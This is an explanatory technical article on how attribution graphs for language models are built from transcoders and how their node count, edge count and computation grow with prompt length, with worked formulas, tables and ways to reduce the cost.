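# How Attribution Graphs Grow with Prompt Length: Size, Computation and Ways to Fit Longer Inputs

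## What an attribution graph is and how it is built

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps by which a language model produced one output from one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, components that respond to a recognisable pattern in the text such as a word, a topic or a grammatical role. Each edge has a number showing how much one node raised or lowered another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these graphs to form hypotheses about a model, which they then test by altering features and measuring the change in output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda set out the core of the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave it its present form in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). Each additional token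 adds nodes, so the length of the prompt largely determines the size of the graph and the computation it takes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. Each place in the sequence is a token position, and at each one the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) that begins as the token's embedding and then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. For layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

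$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell,t)} + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)}\big)$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and one can ask how much each layer added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

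### Why features, and what a transcoder does

The neurons inside the MLPs, the obvious units for a map of this process, have two drawbacks. Most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Their activations are also seldom exactly zero, so it is hard to tell which neurons matter on a given prompt. *ADAG* (2026) still builds its graphs from MLP neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues expect raw neurons to yield useful findings too.

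An older remedy, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features. These features describe what the model represents at one place, but not how an MLP turns its input into its output. Tracing a feature before an MLP to a feature after it still means going through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a connection found on one input may not hold on the next.

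A transcoder takes the place of the MLP. It receives the same input $x$ and learns to reproduce the MLP's output through a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at once:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned parameters, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature's activation. A feature's encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) determines how strongly it responds to a given input. The feature then adds its decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), scaled by its activation, to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to minimise the squared difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations.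 Other groups impose sparsity directly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps only the 48 largest activations at each layer and token position.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses transcoders for the Qwen-3 models with hidden layers of 163,840 features, nearly all of which are zero on any one token. A feature is active at a given layer and token position if its value there is non-zero, and a feature active at two positions counts as two nodes. In a small blind test on a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

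The transcoder described so far is per-layer, meaning it writes to the MLP output of one layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature also takes its input at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore sums contributions from features at all layers up to $\ell$. One feature can then replace several near-duplicates in successive layers, which makes the graph simpler. For a model of $L$ layers, a cross-layer transcoder needs roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a per-layer one.

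It is less settled whether cross-layer transcoders are worth the extra resources. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in an overview that researchers from five organisations published on Neuronpedia, found that cross-layer transcoders for the small model GPT-2 generally did better than per-layer ones even with the same number of parameters, though the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a LessWrong write-up of a one-week research sprint, raised a more worrying objection by showing that these transcoders can skip steps. If features A cause features B and B cause C, the graph may show A causing C directly and leave out B.

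### The local replacement model

Substituting transcoders for all the MLPs at once gives a replacement model, which only roughly approximates the original, and small errors in one layer compound in the next. With their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

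To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. They replace the MLPs with transcoders and, at every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's output. They then hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed at their recorded values. The resulting model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. It is called "local" because the errors and attention patterns would differ on another prompt.

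Freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors makes it possible to calculate exactly how much one feature contributes to a later feature's input. An attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) first computes weights that determine how much each position draws from each earlier one, which is a nonlinear step. It then uses these weights to add up linearly transformed vectors from those positions, which is a linear step once the weights are constants. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size, which is also nonlinear unless the divisor is fixed. With both the weights and divisors fixed, the steps between one feature's output and a later feature's input involve only addition and multiplication by constants.

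The MLPs do not make the direct paths nonlinear, because features have replaced them and each path ends at the first feature it enters. An effect that runs through an intermediate feature appears as two edges. A feature's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU or other threshold, is therefore the sum of its incoming edge weights, plus a constant where the transcoders have bias terms.

As a result, the graph shows what information attention moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that attention went to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. They report that this omission made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the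 online series in which Anthropic's team publishes, introduced a way to decompose attention as well.

The local replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model even when their outputs are identical. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

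- Token embeddings, one for each token position in the prompt. They have outgoing edges only.
- Active features, one for each feature with a non-zero value at a given layer and token position.
- Error nodes, one for each layer and token position, holding the difference $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$. They too have outgoing edges only, since nothing in the transcoder accounts for them.
- Output logits, one for each candidate next token that the researcher wants to explain. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present in *circuit-tracer* takes the most probable tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

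Error nodes make the graph's sums match the model's actual values, but nobody can interpret them, and they can dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request spelled in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal past those nodes to the text.

An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ in a later layer, at the same or a later token position. Its weight is the amount that the source contributes directly to the target's value. In words, this is the source's activation, times the degree to which the source's decoder vector, once the frozen model has carried it to the target, lines up with the target's encoder vector. For per-layer transcoders, Yang and colleagues write it as:

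$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; \big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}\big)^{\top} J_{s \to t}\; f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

- $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge weight, a single number that may be negative.
- $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt.
- $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the source's decoder vector and $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ the target's encoder vector. Both have as many entries as the residual stream.
- $J_{s \to t}$ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that links the residual stream at the source's layer and position to the residual stream at the target's, with all nonlinear parts held constant.

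The Jacobian is a sum over every route from source to target. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight between two positions. When source and target share a position and no attention head intervenes, the formula reduces (ignoring normalisation) to the source's activation times the dot product of the two vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues began with this simpler formula, in which only the activation varies with the prompt.

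For example, suppose a feature on the third token has activation 5, and a head at the sixth token attends to the third with weight 0.4. Suppose also that the feature's decoder vector, after multiplication by the head's matrix, has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder vector of a feature at the sixth token. The path through this head then contributes 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the edge between the two features. On a prompt where the attention weight was 0.1 and the other values were the same, it would contribute only 0.25.

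The formula changes slightly for the remaining edges. An embedding or error node has no activation or decoder vector, so its own vector replaces $a_s f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$. For a logit, the target's vector is the one the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. With a cross-layer transcoder, the formula sums over all the layers before the target's layer to which the source writes. In practice, a single backward pass, which computes gradients starting at the target, gives all the edges into it at once.

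### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with an example that uses an invented name. They gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The tokeniser marks capitals with a separate Caps Lock token, so "dag" is a single token and there is one logit to explain.

The transcoder turns each position into a list of active features, roughly a hundred per token in the researchers' models. The researchers started from the "dag" logit, computed the edges into it and into the features that feed into it, and pruned the nodes and edges that had little influence on the result. They then read text examples that activate each remaining feature, labelled it, and grouped features that play the same role. For example, three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases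 and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt.

The remaining diagram had three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position of the acronym. Those feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which raise its logit. Other features that are active inside an acronym also raise the logit. "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, an effect the method cannot trace.

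To check the diagram, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Features downstream of the reversed group weakened, largely in line with the graph's edges. For example, the features that promote "DA" weakened when either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group was reversed. This is decent evidence for the paths shown, but the tests held attention fixed, as the graph does, so they could not have revealed anything the graph misses for that reason.

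Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

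An attribution graph covers one prompt and one predicted token. It may include several logits, but these are all candidates for the same next position. Finding the California features, for example, required tracing a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds in general. Each token the model writes also joins the input for the next one, so explaining every token of a hundred-token answer would take a hundred graphs, each covering one more token position than the last.

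## How nodes and edges multiply with each token

The size of an attribution graph before pruning depends mostly on the number of token positions in the prompt, $n$, the number of layers with a transcoder, $L$, and the average number of active features per layer and token position, $k$. The number of nodes grows in proportion to $n$, while the number of possible edges grows roughly with $n^2$.

### Counting the nodes

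A prompt has $nL$ combinations of layer and token position. Each has $k$ active features and at most one error node. There are also $n$ token embeddings and a few output logits, whose number does not depend on the length of the prompt. The total is therefore

$$nLk + nL + n + \text{logits}$$

Each token position has $K = Lk$ active features, counted over all layers. Researchers report sparsity as "L0", the average number of features active per token, but L0 can mean either $k$ or $K$. For a per-layer transcoder it is normally $k$, because each layer has its own transcoder. The L0 that Ameisen and colleagues report for a cross-layer transcoder is $K$. In a model with 26 layers, confusing the two changes the node count by a factor of 26 and the edge count by a factor of 676.

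### Counting the edges

An edge between two features runs from an earlier layer to a later one, and from one token position to the same or a later position. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives each edge six indices: the layer, position and feature number of the source, and the same three for the target. The number of possible edges is the number of permitted combinations:

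- Layers: $L(L-1)/2$ pairs in which the source's layer comes first.
- Positions: $n(n+1)/2$ pairs, of which $n$ have source and target at the same position.
- Features: $k^2$ pairs for each choice of layers and positions.

Multiplying the three gives

$$E = k^2 \cdot \frac{L(L-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

With two layers, three tokens and two active features at each layer and position, there are 12 feature nodes. One pair of layers, six pairs of positions and four pairs of features give 24 possible edges. A fourth token would add four nodes and 16 possible edges, because each of its two second-layer features can receive an edge from both first-layer features at each of the four positions.

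The formula is the same for cross-layer transcoders, because a source's effects on one target through several layers add up to a single edge.

For large $n$ and $L$, the formula puts the number of possible edges at approximately a quarter of the square of the number of feature nodes. This is because about half of all ordered pairs of nodes have their layers in the right order, and about half of those also have their positions in the right order.

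Nearly all of these edges have nonzero weight, because attention normally gives every earlier position a positive weight, however small. The one systematic exception is edges from last-layer features at earlier positions to the final position's prediction. These edges are zero because no attention layer follows, so a last-layer feature can affect only the prediction at its own position. In a 17-layer graph of a 200-token prompt, the last-layer features at earlier positions receive about 12% of the possible edges, even though they cannot affect the final position's prediction.

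### The size of a graph at 20, 200 and 1,000 tokens

The 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so its transcoder covers 17 layers. The table uses their rough figure of a hundred active features per token position, spread evenly over those layers, so $k$ is about 5.9. All the entries are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Tokens | Feature nodes | Error nodes (at most) | Possible feature-to-feature edges | Edges added by one more token |
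|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 340 | 1 million | 99,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 3,400 | 95 million | 950,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 17,000 | 2.4 billion | 4.7 million |

Lengthening a prompt from 20 tokens to 200 multiplies the nodes by 10 and the edges by 96. Each new token adds another hundred features, but these can receive edges from every earlier position, so the 201st token adds almost ten times as many edges as the 21st.

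Published descriptions of real graphs are less exact but agree with the first row. Ameisen and colleagues say the number of edges "can grow to the millions even for short prompts". Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, say circuits from cross-layer transcoders contain thousands of nodes even when the prompt is short. Neither paper gives a prompt length for these remarks, so they confirm only the order of magnitude.

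The table leaves out edges from the other kinds of node. An error node can have an edge to every feature in a later layer at the same or a later position, and these edges would add 17% to the edge column. Edges from embeddings would add another 2%. Both counts also grow with the square of the prompt length. Edges into the logits grow only linearly, and even with ten logits there are at most 236,000 of them at 200 tokens.

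The share of edges that join two features at the same position also falls as the prompt gets longer, from about one in ten at 20 tokens to one in a hundred at 200 and one in five hundred at 1,000. All other edges pass through attention. In a long prompt, almost every edge therefore represents an effect that the method can measure but whose attention patterns it does not explain.

Software may also set aside space for pairs that cannot have an edge. Hanna and colleagues warn that the adjacency matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of target and source nodes, becomes "prohibitively large" as the input gets longer. If it had a row and a column for every node, the matrix for the 200-token example would have about 557 million entries, of which only about a fifth could be nonzero.

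### What raises or lowers the number of active features

The edge formula contains $k^2$ as well as $n^2$, so doubling the number of active features per token adds about as many edges as doubling the prompt length. The choice of transcoder can therefore affect the number of edges as much as the choice of text.

A transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output better when it can use more features, but a sparsity penalty during training discourages it from activating many. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty built on the tanh function, which rises at first and then levels off. A very strong activation is therefore penalized little more than a moderate one, and the penalty is close to a fixed amount for each active feature. A coefficient sets that amount. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. The "hundred features per token" in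 the table is thus partly a design decision. Someone who wanted smaller graphs could train for fewer active features, but the reconstruction would be worse, and more of each MLP's output would end up in error nodes.

The same penalty coefficient can have very different effects at different depths. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a transcoder with 4,096 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. A coefficient of $10^{-6}$ worked from layer 6 upwards, but the transcoders at several earlier layers collapsed. At layer 0, only 2.7 features were active on an average token, and 99.29% of the features had died, leaving about 29 in use. Removing the penalty at the affected layers brought features back without harming reconstruction.

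The number of nodes each token adds depends partly on the transcoder's activation rule. A plain ReLU keeps every positive value, so only training keeps the number of active features low. JumpReLU also removes weak activations by setting a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Under both rules the number of active features varies from token to token, and L0 is an average. A top-k transcoder keeps a fixed number of the largest values at each layer and position. This makes the number of nodes predictable before the model runs, but it gives every token the same number, whether the token is a comma or a surname.

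For raw neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, recommend a top-k rule that keeps about the 50 largest activations.

A transcoder's dictionary is its full set of learned features. Whether a wider dictionary means more active features depends on how the transcoder was trained. A top-k rule fixes the number of active features, so width makes no difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with between about 32,000 and a million features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and each kept 64 active. With a sparsity penalty, results vary. Ameisen and colleagues kept the penalty's coefficient constant for their 18-layer model, and the number of active features (L0) stayed roughly the same as the dictionary grew. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, L0 rose with dictionary size, so they raised the coefficient to compensate.

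Hanna and Ameisen note that cross-layer transcoders generally need fewer active features than per-layer transcoders for the same reconstruction error. One reason is that they merge near-duplicate features in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph in Ameisen and colleagues has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph merges them all into features at layer 1.

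The formula assumes the same $k$ at every layer, but in real dictionaries $k$ varies. For a fixed total $K$, uneven layers allow fewer edges, because two features in the same layer cannot be connected. This variation may be hard to control. The LessWrong commenter jakob hansen, who trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models, tried a different way of combining decoder sizes in the penalty and saw little change in how much L0 varied between layers.

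**Unusual tokens.** An average can also hide large differences between positions. The first position is usually the outlier, since many language models produce abnormally large activation vectors there, and neither ReLU nor JumpReLU limits how many features such a vector can activate. Suppose the first position in the example had 1,000 active features instead of 100. At 20 tokens, the number of possible edges would rise from 1 million to 2.3 million. At 200 tokens it would rise by only about 9%, because the extra edges grow linearly with $n$ while the total grows with $n^2$. Text unlike the training data, such as the scrambled malware request, can instead produce mostly error nodes at its positions.

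The number of distinct features in a graph does not grow in proportion to prompt length, because some features are active at many positions. Shabalin and Piotrowski identified transcoder features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all activations. Many of the nodes that a new token adds in those layers therefore probably repeat features already in the graph.

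### The same prompt with reported feature counts

Replacing the figure of 100 with reported values changes the result by orders of magnitude. Ameisen and colleagues measured an L0 of 88 for the largest dictionary of their 18-layer model and 235 for the largest dictionary of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an L0 of 6 for a per-layer transcoder at layer 12 and an L0 of 13 for one at layer 21. These transcoders come from Gemma Scope, the Google collection that the circuit-tracer library also uses for this model. Gemma Scope offers several transcoders per layer, and the documentation by Hanna and colleagues describes a preset that loads the one with the lowest L0.

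The table below applies the formulas to a 200-token prompt. The Gemma-2-2B rows show the results if every layer had the lower or the higher of the two reported values. The last row shows the results if all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B had a top-k transcoder with 64 active features, like those that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for one layer.

| Model and transcoder | Active features per token position | Feature nodes at 200 tokens | Possible feature-to-feature edges |
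|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model, cross-layer | 88 | 17,600 | 73 million |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, cross-layer | 235 | 47,000 | up to 555 million |
| Gemma-2-2B, per-layer, 6 per layer | 156 | 31,200 | 235 million |
| Gemma-2-2B, per-layer, 13 per layer | 338 | 67,600 | 1.1 billion |
| Gemma 3 4B, per-layer, 64 per layer | 2,176 | 435,200 | 46 billion |

The figure for Haiku is an upper limit because Anthropic has not published the model's number of layers. The Gemma-2-2B rows are based on only two of the model's 26 layers, so they give a plausible range, not an estimate for any particular graph.

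The last row has more than 600 times as many possible edges as the first, for a prompt of the same length. The first table gives 95 million possible edges for a 200-token prompt. The top-k setup would pass that number at nine tokens, and Gemma-2-2B with 13 active features per layer would pass it at 59. Prompt length is therefore a poor guide to the size of a graph unless you also know the number of active features.

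### The extra cost of explaining attention patterns

All these counts treat attention patterns as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain why a head attended where it did, which requires a second, larger count.

For each pair of positions, an attention head computes a score from two vectors. One comes from the query position, which is gathering information, and the other from the key position, which may supply it. A function called softmax then turns the scores for all available key positions into weights that sum to one. Before the softmax, the score is

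$$\text{score}_h(i, j) = x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(h)}\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at query position $i$ and key position $j$, and $W_{QK}^{(h)}$ is a matrix that belongs to head $h$. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of active features, a bias and an error term. Multiplying out the two sums splits the score into separate terms, each pairing one component at the query with one at the key. If $m$ features are active at each position, there are $(m+2)^2$ terms.

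Most terms measure how two features together raised or lowered the head's score. With 100 active features on each side, a single head's score for one pair of positions has 10,404 terms. A 200-token prompt has 20,100 pairs of positions, so each head has 209 million terms, more than twice the number of feature-to-feature edges in the whole 17-layer example. A hypothetical model with 18 layers of 8 heads would have 30 billion. Ameisen and colleagues foresaw this "quadratic explosion in complexity" when they suggested the approach. The number of terms grows quadratically with both the number of active features and the length of the prompt.

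Because of softmax, a head's attention weight on one token depends on its scores for all the others, which makes it difficult to study one pair of positions alone. A full explanation of why the head attends to that token must also cover the tokens that get little weight. For the last position of a 200-token prompt, that means 200 scores and about 2 million terms for each head. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for the positions that get little weight, but they have no automatic way to identify which ones mattered.

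Finding each head's share of an edge, to decide which head to examine, would require separating the routes between two features. The Jacobian in an ordinary edge sums these routes without listing them, and their number grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. In a model with 8 heads per layer, a route has nine options at each layer, counting the residual stream. Two features at the same position and five layers apart are therefore joined by $9^5 = 59{,}049$ routes. Features at different positions are joined by even more, because routes can also differ in the intermediate tokens they pass through.

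Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer of the residual stream and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can pass through more than one head in succession. Each edge can then have a separate number, called a head loading, for every head that contributed to it. Connecting only adjacent layers also cuts the number of layer pairs from $L(L-1)/2$ to $L-1$, or from 136 to 16 in a 17-layer graph. But each edge has as many head loadings as the layer has heads, and effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear.

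In practice, researchers read only a small fraction of the billions of terms. They pick an edge, use the head loadings to find the heads that carried it, and list the terms of those heads' scores by size. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation by altering about 3–10% of the model's heads. A few kinds of term often stand out. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" at the query pair with features for "the token after Mary" at the key, and features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. Pairings between these two groups contribute little.

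Neuronpedia, which hosts many of these graphs, takes a similar approach in a newer type of graph for Qwen3-1.7B that adds separate nodes for attention. For each attention node, it lists only the single features and query–key pairs that contribute most to the attention score.

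## One backward pass for every node explained

Computing the edges of an attribution graph takes far more work than running the model. One forward pass over the prompt sets up the local replacement model. The program then goes through the target nodes one at a time, running a backward pass for each.

### How a program computes one row

Hanna and Ameisen give the clearest account of the procedure, for per-layer transcoders:

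1. Choose a target, either a feature or a logit, and take the vector that represents it in the edge formula (for a feature, its encoder vector).
2. Inject the vector as a gradient where the target takes its input. A feature takes its input just before the MLP at its own layer and token position, and a logit after the last layer at the final position. In code, this amounts to taking the dot product of the vector with the residual stream at that point and calling the software's ordinary backward function.
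3. Run the gradient back towards the embeddings. It travels along the residual stream and, through attention heads, to earlier positions. Stop-gradients (instructions to treat a quantity as a constant) keep it out of the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs.
4. Wherever a source node writes to the residual stream, take the dot product of the gradient there with the vector the source adds (for a feature, its activation times its decoder vector). The result is the edge weight.
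5. Store all the weights as one row of the adjacency matrix and go on to the next target.

The stop-gradient on MLP outputs restricts the row to direct effects. Without it, the gradient would continue through intermediate features, and the graph would count their indirect effects twice.

For example, suppose a model has a two-number residual stream and two token positions, and the target is a second-layer feature at the second position with encoder vector (1, 2). One attention head sits between the two MLPs. It swaps the two numbers of each vector it moves, and at the second position it gives each position a weight of 0.5. The backward pass gives a gradient of 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5) at the first position. At the second position, the gradient is (1, 2) from the residual stream plus (1, 0.5) from the head, or (2, 2.5). A first-layer feature at the first position with activation 3 and decoder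 vector (1, 0) therefore has an edge of 3 × 1 = 3 to the target. A first-layer feature at the second position with activation 2 and decoder vector (0, −1) has an edge of 2 × (−2.5) = −5. Each additional first-layer feature needs only another dot product with one of these two gradients.

One backward pass gives all of a target's incoming edges because the gradient at a given layer and position determines how much the target would change if any vector were added there. The same gradient can therefore be used for every source that writes to that layer and position.

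The gradient for one target can't be reused for another, because the pass computes only the product of the frozen Jacobian $J$ and that target's encoder vector, not $J$ itself. If the program injected two encoder vectors together, it would get the sum of their two rows, since the frozen model is linear, and could not separate them. It could recover the whole Jacobian for one layer and position by injecting each dimension of the residual stream in turn, but that would take one pass per dimension, usually thousands. One pass per active feature takes only about six passes for each layer and position in the 17-layer example.

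Error nodes and embeddings have no incoming edges, so they need no backward pass. At 200 tokens, the example has 20,000 features and up to ten logits to trace, while as many as 3,400 error nodes and 200 embeddings need only dot products. A program could instead fill the matrix by columns, following each source's effect forwards, but it would also need a run for every error node and embedding, about 18% more runs in this case.

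### Why the work grows faster than the number of features

Ameisen and colleagues describe the computation for a graph as "linear in the number of active features in the prompt" and say the backward passes take up most of it. The linear relationship holds for a prompt of fixed length. If one transcoder activates twice as many features as another on the same text, the program runs twice as many passes of the same size. By this measure, the Gemma 3 4B setup with 2,176 active features per token position needs about 25 times as many passes as the 18-layer model with 88, although its graph has over 600 times as many possible edges.

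A longer prompt adds feature nodes and makes every backward pass longer. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives a common rule of thumb that a training backward pass takes about $4PD$ arithmetic operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A pass over 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 50 times as many operations as a pass over 20. The longer prompt also has 50 times as many feature nodes, so the total work is at least 50 × 50 = 2,500 times as much. In general, the work grows at least as fast as $n^2$, where $n$ is the prompt length.

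It grows faster still when attention takes up much of each pass. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by fixed matrices, called projections, which costs an amount proportional to $n$. It also mixes vectors between pairs of positions, which costs an amount proportional to $n^2$. A set of worked exercises also titled *Transformer Math* puts the point where the two costs are equal at a prompt length of twice the width of the residual stream, $d$. That comparison covers all of a head's computation. The frozen backward pass skips the part that forms the attention pattern, which removes half the projections and half the pairwise work, so the crossover stays at $2d$. With $K$ active features per token position, the total is then

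$$\text{work} \;\propto\; Kn \left(n + \frac{n^2}{2d}\right) = K\left(n^2 + \frac{n^3}{2d}\right)$$

where $Kn$ is the number of passes and the bracket is the cost of each. While the prompt is much shorter than $2d$, the work grows roughly with $n^2$. Far beyond $2d$, it grows roughly with $n^3$.

The table applies this formula to the example with 100 active features per token position, assuming a residual stream 2,000 numbers wide. The last two columns are relative to the 20-token prompt.

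| Tokens | Backward passes for features | Average feature-to-feature edges per pass | Cost of one pass | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 490 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4,700 | 10 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 24,000 | 62 | 3,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 235,000 | 1,740 | 870,000 |

Going from 20 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the work by 2,500 without attention and by about 3,100 with it. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the work by another 280, compared with 100 for $n^2$ growth alone.

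The number of dot products in step 4 also grows with $n^2$, but they make up only about 1% of the arithmetic in this example, even with a cross-layer transcoder whose features have several decoder vectors each.

For Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters, the lower of the two feature counts is 156 per token position, so a 200-token prompt needs 31,200 backward passes. At the training rate of $4PD$, these take about $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the same model would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or roughly 210 hours on one H100 GPU. A full 200-token graph would therefore take about 1/7,600 as much computation as the training run, a 1,000-token graph about 1/300, and a 10,000-token graph about a third.

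These are upper limits, because a training pass also computes gradients for the parameters and sends gradients through the MLPs, and attribution does neither. In a standard transformer layer, skipping both cuts the arithmetic of a pass on a short prompt to about a twelfth.

### What a program can save

**Batching.** GPUs normally process several inputs at once, arranged along the batch dimension. An attribution program can fill that dimension with copies of one prompt and inject a different target's vector into each copy. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces how relevance flows between a model's hidden states, adopts this method from transcoder graphs because separate passes would take too much computation. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, processes 64 targets at a time. At that batch size, the 20,000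 features of the 200-token example take 313 calls to the backward function.

Batching speeds up the computation without changing the total arithmetic, since each copy still carries its own gradient through every layer. It is faster because the GPU reads each weight from memory once for all 64 gradients and has enough work to keep its processors busy. Short prompts should benefit most, because a single pass over 20 tokens leaves much of a modern GPU idle, while one over several thousand tokens may not. Batching also takes more memory, because the GPU must hold 64 sets of gradients, and each set grows with the length of the prompt.

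*ADAG* reduces computation in a related way for graphs of neurons. Its code keeps the record of the forward computation between backward passes instead of rebuilding it for each one.

A target receives no edges from later layers or later positions, so its backward pass can skip them. The average target sits about halfway up the model and halfway along the prompt. Skipping all the later layers and positions would therefore reduce the projection work to about a quarter of that in a full-length pass from the last layer, and the pairwise attention work to about a sixth. These fractions stay the same as the prompt grows, so a 1,000-token prompt would still take at least roughly 2,500 times as much work as a 20-token one.

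Skipping the layers above the target is easy, because the gradient starts at the target's layer. But the program usually stores all positions in one array, so it will multiply zeros for the later positions unless it cuts the array short. Batching also reduces the saving, because a batch that mixes targets from many layers must start at the highest of them. Restricting each batch to one layer and position would avoid this, but it would leave only about six targets per batch in the example.

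When a graph joins only adjacent layers, like those of Kamath and colleagues, each backward pass can stop after one layer, which saves much more computation. But the number of targets still grows with the prompt.

Last-layer features at earlier positions cannot affect the final position's prediction, so a program can leave out their rows without losing any path to the output. These features make up about 6% of the targets in the 17-layer example.

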